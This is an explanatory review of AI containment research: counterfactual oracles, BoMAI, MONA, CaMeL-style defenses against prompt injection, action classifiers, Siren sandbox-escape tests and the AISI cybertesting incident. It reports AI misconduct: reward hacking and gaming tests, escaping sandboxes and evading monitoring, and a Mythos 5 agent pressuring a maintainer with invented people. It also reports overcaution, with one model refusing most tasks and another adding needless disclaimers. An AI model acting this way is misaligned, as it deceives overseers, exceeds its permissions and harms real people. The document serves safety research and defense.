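| Expected reward for a counterfactual oracle | 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003 | 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 |

An ordinary oracle, which is rewarded whenever it is right, has a higher expected reward if it gives the manipulative answer, whereas the counterfactual oracle has a higher expected reward if it gives the honest one. This holds however rare erasures are, because making them rarer reduces the expected reward for both answers in the same proportion. But the oracle learns only from erasures, so at a rate of 1 in 100, it would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers.

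Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For example, a company that would have made 6 ended up making 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero only on predictions that nobody read. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions that people read could have predicted 10.5 for the same company and made that come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

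The counterfactual oracle thus describes a world in which it said nothing, which often differs from the world its readers live in. This is an advantage for warnings because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions they can prevent from coming true. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning, so people don't lose any real answers.

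The design suits a narrow range of questions. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, people must test the treatment after an erasure, or the automated system will have no result to score. They also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

The scoring system must also resist manipulation, which would be a serious problem with the coding agent. A program could score the agent's repair of auth.ts by running it against hidden tests, without anyone reading the code, but the code might attack the scoring program when it runs.

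Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits an oracle to a list of answers that people consider safe. They warn that its reward should depend only on its next answer, because an oracle that also maximized future rewards could give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together.

### A sealed room and a goal that ends at the door

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines this kind of short-term goal with a physical box. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages on a screen and types back replies and rewards between 0 and 1. An episode is a fixed number of these exchanges, and the agent tries to maximize only the current episode's total reward. If the operator presses a button to leave, the agent gets 0 for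 every remaining exchange, and then the door opens.

The agent may be able to persuade the operator to leave, as Yudkowsky persuaded some of his gatekeepers to let him out, but it would gain nothing by doing so. In an episode of ten exchanges, an agent that talked the operator into leaving after the fourth would give up as many as 6 points. Anything the operator then did for it outside would come too late to add to its score.

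BoMAI's containment requires both the room and the short-term goal. An agent in the same room that cared about future episodes could persuade the operator to leave and rig its later rewards. An agent with BoMAI's goal but a network connection could hire someone to threaten the operator before the episode ended. With both restrictions in place, the agent's actions can't affect the outside world in time to change any reward it cares about.

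The proposed room goes well beyond an air gap. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises while the door should be closed, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues say that a large company could afford the room and that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's.

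A harder problem is making sure the agent learns that outside events can't affect its reward. BoMAI compares many possible models of the world and plans with the most probable one. The reward could be the number the operator types in one model and the number stored in the computer's memory in another. These numbers match as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But an agent that used the memory model might trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changed the stored number.

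Cohen and colleagues try to rule out such models by penalizing the memory a model uses during an episode. A model that needs *n* memory cells starts with a probability proportional to β*ⁿ*, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, ten extra cells make a model about a thousand times less probable. A model that tracks the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. Memory used between episodes, when the operator can come and go, is not penalized.

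They call a model benign if the episode's rewards don't depend on anything the agent causes outside the room. Their main theorem is that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it learns.

The proof of safety needs three assumptions:

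- The true model of the world is among those the agent considers. This makes BoMAI impossible to run, since it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one. The evidence is thin: in ten simple simulated environments, AI programs for larger environments tended to use larger networks.
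- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The theorem also doesn't indicate when the agent will become safe. Cohen and colleagues argue that it would learn early on that an open door means no more reward, long before it knew enough to make elaborate plans for the outside world. That is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

Even if BoMAI worked perfectly, it would try to convince the operator, who might not recognize a wrong answer. It could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward. Cohen and colleagues reply that it could cause that damage only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. But people would want to use its answers. Although BoMAI would have no reason to put a back door in auth.ts for later use, it would also have no reason to avoid a harmful mistake that the operator wouldn't notice.

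### Training an agent to plan only one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a short horizon on real models in *MONA*. They applied it to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded actions more likely. Ordinarily, an action also gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to take an early step just because it makes a later score easier to get, even if the designers would object. This is one kind of reward hacking, which is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

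MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It rewards each action using only its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

- Ordinary training maximizes *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …, often giving later rewards less weight.
- MONA maximizes *r*₁ + *a*₁, where *a*₁ is the overseer's approval, and then treats the next action in the same way.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer's opinion of its current action.

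The researchers tested MONA on three tasks. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model judged whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. Agents trained with MONA got lower measured scores but wrote better code. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

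In the second task, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the new text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an identical English applicant's with suspicion. When the researchers switched the nationalities, this agent's accuracy fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

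The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent did not.

MONA failed when the approval depended on results. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model finished each application, and the researchers used the copy's score as the approval. The agent learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy's decisions came to depend on nationality. An overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible without seeing how it turns out, even though results are often easiest to measure.

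Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples. The figures for ordinary training and perfect approval come from data Google DeepMind released, so only the last row is a new result.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
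| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer seems safe but nearly useless. However, that run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and the agent could barely push a box, so it had little chance to cheat. Heath's experiment does not show whether longer training would make the agent competent or bring the cheating back.

None of these tasks involved escaping a sandbox. For a coding agent, MONA would mainly remove the reward for preparatory steps that the overseer didn't approve of, such as loosening a permission now to make a later test easier to pass. It can't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. It would also make it hard for an agent to discover good strategies that people don't understand.

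In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the agents of the time, because they thought the agents were too weak, and their work too low in stakes, to pose much risk. They recommended better monitoring instead. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by September 2026 agents often cheated on automated tests and reasoned explicitly about fooling the grader, so the case for accepting some loss of performance from MONA is probably stronger now.

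### When training produces a different goal

BoMAI pursues its reward because Cohen and colleagues defined it that way. Real agents get their goals from training, and those goals may not match the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing, from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent learns a different goal from the one they rewarded. A better reward can fix misspecification without fixing misgeneralization.

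The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses to get reward without completing its task rather than complete the task without reward. It argues that common training methods won't generally produce one. These methods use reward to adjust the model's weights after the model acts, so the model doesn't need to have reward as a goal or even have a concept of it. But training could still produce a reward optimizer, because planning to get reward is one way to score well.

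Suppose a company trains its coding agent in separate sessions and rewards it in each one for passing tests before the session ends. The agent might learn to care only about its score in the current session, as BoMAI does, or it might learn to care about something that sounds better, such as whether customers can log in. Customers log in after the session is over, so the second goal gives the agent a reason to affect the outside world, perhaps by keeping its access in case something breaks. Both goals earn much the same reward, so the company might see no difference between the two agents during training.

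*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to look for such a difference. The researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained one copy on made-up documents in which the automated grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

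| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's beliefs about the grader strongly affected whether it kept its promise. This is evidence that training can produce the reward-following agents that the incentive designs need, at least on tasks like these. But the same reward process had produced a much less responsive model earlier in training, so designers can't assume that a given reward will lead to a given goal. They would also have to make sure that the agent's beliefs about its reward were correct, because an agent that wrongly expected rewards after the door opened could still make plans for the outside world.

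Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may also seek reward to protect some other goal, for example by behaving well so that nobody retrains it. During training, it could look just like a model that values reward for its own sake, but it would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they lost power over it. Such an agent might behave perfectly in BoMAI's room for many episodes while waiting for an operator it could use.

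MONA and the counterfactual oracle are still partly useful even if the agent learns a different goal. MONA doesn't reward an early step for making later cheating possible, and the oracle is never rewarded for a self-fulfilling prophecy, so training doesn't directly encourage either habit. A model could still bring such habits from earlier training. Utility indifference offers no comparable benefit unless designers can edit the agent's actual goals. BoMAI's room would still confine an agent with any goal until the operator left. After that, an agent that cared about the outside world could influence it through what the operator had learned.

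## Separating the agent's planning from untrusted content

An agent with harmless incentives can still do damage if an outsider gives it a new task. The harness adds each tool's output to the text the model already has, so the user's request and a stranger's email end up in the same text. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, so the agent may follow a sentence in the email that reads like an order. All four agents examined in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

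Developers can train a model to resist instructions planted in untrusted text, but this defence depends entirely on the model's judgement, and an attacker can keep trying. Alternatively, the harness can keep untrusted text away from the model that plans, so that even an easily fooled model can't obey the planted instructions because it never receives them.

### A planner that never reads the mail

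In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent between two models: a planner, which decides which tools to use but receives only the user's request, and a reader, which processes untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The planner writes the whole plan as a short program before any tool runs. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program and stores each result under a name. The planner can use these names in its program, but it never receives the results themselves.

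Suppose the developer asks an email assistant to summarize this week's emails about the login project and send the summary to Priya, the developer's manager. One of the emails comes from an outsider and contains an instruction to forward the latest password-reset message to an outside address. An ordinary agent would read this halfway through the job and might add the forwarding to its plan. CaMeL's plan is already complete:

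| Step in the plan | What carries it out | What the hostile email can change |
|---|---|---|
| Find this week's emails about the login project | Search tool | Nothing, though it is among the results |
| Summarize them | The reader | The content of the summary |
| Look up Priya's address in the company directory | Directory tool | Nothing |
| Send the summary to that address | Email tool | Only the text Priya receives |

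No step in the plan forwards a password-reset message, and the reader can't add a step that does. Even if the hostile email completely takes over the reader, the reader can only return a bad summary.

### Labels on every value

A fixed plan can still go wrong if an attacker supplies the data it uses. Suppose the developer had asked the assistant to send the summary to "the project lead", and the plan had the reader find the lead's address in the emails. The outsider could claim to be the new lead. The interpreter would follow the plan exactly and send the summary to the outsider.

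CaMeL labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from several values inherits the restrictions on all of them. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule for that tool. If the rule for sending email requires an address from the user or the company directory, an address from any other source fails the check.

Labels can also block things the user wants. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a similar system from Microsoft, and suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. Say Sam wrote one of the emails to the developer and Priya, while the outsider wrote only to the developer. The permitted readers of a summary of both are

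{Sam, developer, Priya} ∩ {outsider, developer} = {developer}.

A strict rule would stop the agent from emailing this summary to Priya, even though the developer asked it to. Somebody would have to loosen the rule or approve the email by hand.

### AgentDojo, with and without the defense

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in simulated applications. Researchers pair each task with attackers' goals, such as stealing a security code, and plant instructions for those goals in the data the agent will read. A later version has 949 such pairs, according to *SecOPD* (2026). Researchers mainly measure how many tasks the agent completes and how many attackers' goals it carries out.

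In CaMeL's original tests, as quoted in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini let through one attack in 963 and completed between 62% and 82% of the tasks in each application. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro let through none but completed only 1.4% of the travel tasks.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested newer models as well. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and compared attacks with and without CaMeL on each agent:

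| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

Going by this table, the best models hardly need CaMeL to resist AgentDojo's standard attacks, which are fixed and well known. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, so caution may explain part of its score. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks. With a filter called PIGuard in place, DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted every standard attack, but 8.2% of the generated attacks succeeded.

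*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar gap for a recent model. None of the selected standard attacks worked, even without a defense. Newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defense and 2.5% with CaMeL. There were probably only about 40 cases, since all the percentages are multiples of 2.5, but the result suggests that CaMeL still helps against unfamiliar attacks.

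### The cost in finished work

In the same test, CaMeL completed 27.5% of the tasks. One of the filters completed 90% but let through 7.5% of the attacks. Many companies would probably still prefer the filter.

CaMeL's planner has to commit to a plan before it sees any tool results. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this caused most failures, because the need for another step often became clear only after a tool had returned its result. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which are better at anticipating what might happen.

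This separation would badly hamper the coding agent. To repair auth.ts, the planner would have to write its program before it had any information about which tests fail or why. The planner could have the reader analyze the error and propose new code, but if the error pointed to another file, the agent could open it only if the plan already allowed for that.

Those maintenance tests used no label rules at all, so they measured only the cost of planning ahead. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured the cost of the rules by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with their own agent, Randori. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

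| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without label rules | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with label rules | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori, rules always on | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

The rules nearly halved the work CaMeL completed and stopped very few additional attacks. Garby and colleagues explain that few were left to stop because, in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attacker needed an action that a legitimate plan for the task would never contain. The rules matter most in the other 47, where a legitimate plan could be enough for the attack to succeed, for instance because it already included a payment the attacker could redirect.

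### Successors in 2026

Randori has the best combination of security and completed work in that comparison, though 16 tasks are too few to rank it confidently. It tests its program in a simulated environment, where it can safely read error messages and try again, before running the finished version on the real accounts. The planner can also decide in advance to trust a particular piece of outside data, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Both successful attacks exploited endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make the payment specified in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file.

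Randori's interpreter also has a computer-checked proof that labeled data can't influence anything its label forbids. The proof allows two exceptions, which are data the planner has endorsed and information revealed by whether the program finishes. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found leaks in it. In a simplified example, a program could mark a customer as rich and then remove the mark if the customer's secret account balance is low. If the balance is high, the removal never runs, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret, and a later step can reveal it.

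*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which is designed to reduce how often a person has to step in. Its planner has access to the labels and rules, so it can plan around them. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, it completed 73.2% of AgentDojo's tasks with about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% with about 37. Claude Code's users grew less attentive as its prompts multiplied, so asking less often may well lead users to answer more carefully.

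Memory adds a further weakness, because a hostile instruction that an agent saves can reach its planner later. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give the example of an invoice that lists an attacker's bank account. The agent stores the invoice, and the user later asks the agent to pay it. In their system, later planners see only a description of each stored item, and the item keeps its labels. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with several requests in a row. But the label checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53% to 29%.

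### When one agent trusts another's summary

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

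The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. The coordinator then included the summary, which still contained the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats any request as if it came from a trusted user, so it followed the instruction and wrote a plan to send the details to both Julie and the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", and it accounted for every attack that got past CaMeL in their tests. They also prove that if agents can put tool results into their requests to one another, a system of two or more agents with even one untrusted source can't guarantee that its overall plan is safe from outside text.

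The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into instructions, which go to the receiving planner, and data, which travels separately with its labels attached. The interpreter rejects any instructions that depend on a tool's output. No attack succeeded on any of the five models, but the change reduced the share of tasks completed on the maintenance benchmark by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each takes requests from a single superior. Agents that share a folder or message queue would need a similar separation within it.

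Anthropic warns of the same risk in ordinary multi-agent systems. A helper agent can protect the main agent by reading a suspicious page and returning only a few structured facts. But if the main agent trusts the helper's report more than the page itself because the report came from another agent in the system, an attacker can influence the main agent more through the helper than through the page directly. The main agent should therefore trust a summary no more than its least trustworthy source.

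### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that the agent's tool calls follow a plan made only from the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a version of CaMeL adapted to agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. Their plans usually include a step for dismissing cookie notices. An attacker can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's site while still following its plan.

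The guarantee offers almost no protection if the plan is broad enough. When Garby and colleagues asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planner wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named. Whoever wrote the file could then choose which tools the agent called, and some attacks succeeded when the label rules were off.

The data can also be false. In the email example, the outsider could get the reader to report that the login project had passed its security review. Priya would receive this claim from the developer's own account and might release the code. The plan and the labels would both be correct, and an allowlist wouldn't stop the email, since it would go to the right person.

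The separation also doesn't protect against a planner with bad aims, which can write a harmful step into the plan without reading any untrusted content. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the planner is trustworthy, and Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude alignment failures.

Label rules can still restrict such a planner if they apply to everything it writes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* treats the agent's model as an adversary. Its system, TACIT, hides secret files from the model and uses a compiler to reject any program that would reveal them. In 11 trials where the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them, MiniMax M2.5 revealed them 8 times without this protection and never with it. But these rules control only where information goes, so they wouldn't catch a back door in auth.ts.

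## Shaping what the agent tends to do

CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the model writing the plan is trustworthy. Nobody can prove that a model is trustworthy, but developers can make bad actions rarer by changing the model's policy.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software draws one token after another until the text forms a complete tool request. Suppose a test of auth.ts fails because the sandbox blocks a download. The coding agent might report the problem 90% of the time, search the workspace for a copy of the missing package 8% of the time, and look for a way around the sandbox the other 2%.

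Training changes these percentages by adjusting the model's weights, so it affects every situation the agent encounters, including ones the developers never considered. System instructions, which a developer places before the user's request, change the text the model responds to without changing its weights. A classifier, often a second model, checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those that look harmful before the harness runs them.

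Each of these methods makes a bad action rarer without making it impossible. If a classifier caught 83% of the agent's attempts to get around the sandbox, the 2% would fall to 0.34%. Over 1,000 independent tasks of this kind, the chance that at least one attempt gets past the classifier is

1 − (1 − 0.0034)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 97%.

Halving the rate again would only bring this down to 82%.

The success rate of prompt injection also depends on how persistent the attacker is. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.7, it rose from about 0.1% for one attempt to 5 to 6% after a hundred adaptive attempts. A hundred independent attempts at exactly 0.1% each would succeed at least once 9.5% of the time, so the model did somewhat better than this calculation predicts. Perhaps some of the benchmark's scenarios resisted every attack while a few were easy to exploit, or perhaps Anthropic rounded the 0.1% up. Either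 way, the attacker decides how often to try, and a benchmark can't show how well next year's attacks will work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

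### What training teaches by accident

A flawed task in reinforcement learning can teach a model a bad habit. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several examples. In February 2026, the company noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even when nobody had mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward Anthropic had intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy.

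In April, Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as rewarding cheating or being broken. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks in which models had cheated or could have, to find out what such tasks can do to a policy. It then tested the model in simulations that drew on security incidents from the summer of 2026, where another language model made up the result of every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to its own company and to others. It tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

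The experiment compares the same model before and after training, so it is good evidence that careless training can produce a disposition to escape. It is weaker evidence that the public models are safe, because a language model improvised the test environment, which may differ from a real network in ways that matter. More generally, a developer shapes a model's policy indirectly through training and can test only a sample of its behavior, whereas an administrator can write an access rule directly.

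### Checking each action before it runs

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier makes many of the approval decisions that users used to click through. Anthropic reports that the classifier catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go further than the user wanted. It also blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands.

Even with that 0.4% rate, most blocks could be false alarms. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is overeager. Out of 10,000 commands, the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 overeager ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be false alarms. A stricter setting would catch more overeager commands but also block more harmless ones, and people who see mostly false alarms may stop taking blocks seriously. Anthropic recommends auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

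For its own high-risk tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the sandbox. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. If a model in training loses reward only for the escape attempts such a classifier catches, training will favor the attempts it misses. Anthropic therefore modified the version used in training to avoid encouraging evasion.

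### When the user pastes in the attack

In a phishing exercise run by Anthropic, the prompt arrived in what looked like an ordinary "can you run this for me?" email from a colleague. Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, which shows how much a policy's behavior in one situation can differ from its average behavior.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so 96% is not an estimate of how often phishing works in general. But the model-level defenses were close to useless against that prompt because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic points out that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

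Anthropic could presumably train Claude to be suspicious of any request that involves credentials. But that would also hinder developers with good reasons to use credentials, and an attacker could look for wording that seems more innocent.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

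### Bait outside a weak sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gives an agent a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help finish it. Unlike prompt-injection tests, which measure how an agent responds to an attacker, this test involves no attacker.

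*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes Siren as having 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers, gVisor and virtual machines, all running inside a second, hardened sandbox. The bait might be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The prompt may stress urgency or encourage the agent to search, but it never authorizes it to leave. Anthropic ran more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards it uses in its products.

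Siren distinguishes reaching outside the sandbox from using what is found there, and counts use without reasonable authorization as misaligned. Misaligned use fell from 25.8% of scenarios for Claude Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. It fell further, to between 0.6% and 1.6%, for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

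*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports earlier figures from the model's release. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These rates are higher than Siren's for misaligned use, probably because they include any use of the bait, even when the agent had some reason to think it was allowed.

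The improvement is large on either measure and came within a few months. Anthropic hasn't fully worked out the cause but suspects that training on respecting boundaries helped. Some of the change might also reflect models behaving better when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that such suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. The weaknesses aren't always deliberate. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

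Models reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96% less often when their system instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told them to stop and report if they lacked permission. With these instructions, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. When Anthropic combined the instructions with auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5.

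A zero in a test like this doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Even with 1,700 independent scenarios, it would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 1 in 570. Siren's scenarios share sandboxes and types of bait, so they provide less information than 1,700 independent ones would. Anthropic warns against reading the results as real-world rates or treating the instructions as a substitute for fixing the sandbox.

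The wording of an instruction matters too. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new wording doesn't become false if the sandbox fails. In July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests run on another organization's infrastructure. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic thinks the false statement may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real.

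### Internet access at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident the same July. Its agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities.

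According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, some directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs involved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
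| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

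The behavior went on from July 25 to July 28, while nobody was watching the agents' actions in real time. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and AISI stopped every run within an hour.

No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had left the network open and relied on the models' policies to keep them away from real people, without explicitly instructing them to stay away. It had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. Some prompts also contained errors that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. These errors are only part of the explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

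Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but this figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. It comes from one challenge with the classifiers off, and the runs weren't independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on training. Models from other developers produced similar results. A model can evidently give the right answer about harm without acting on it, so asking a model what it would do is a poor way to measure how it behaves.

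AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI is introducing narrower network controls, and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

### Why no checker can judge every program

Unlike a classifier that misses 17% of bad actions, a checker that never missed one could in principle set a bound on what an agent does rather than just predict it. Alfonseca and colleagues proved in 2021 that no single procedure can do this for every program.

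One formal model divides containment into two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) always finishes and returns "true" if running program *R* on input *D* would harm people, and "false" otherwise. Control(*R*, *D*) blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise.

The proof applies Harm to a program called HaltHarm, which runs an arbitrary program *T* in isolation and does something harmful if *T* finishes. To judge HaltHarm correctly, Harm would have to determine whether *T* finishes, which Turing proved no procedure can do in every case.

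For example, *T* might search the whole numbers for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture and stop when it finds one. The checker would have to settle the conjecture to judge HaltHarm. Other choices of *T* would give the checker any number of similar problems.

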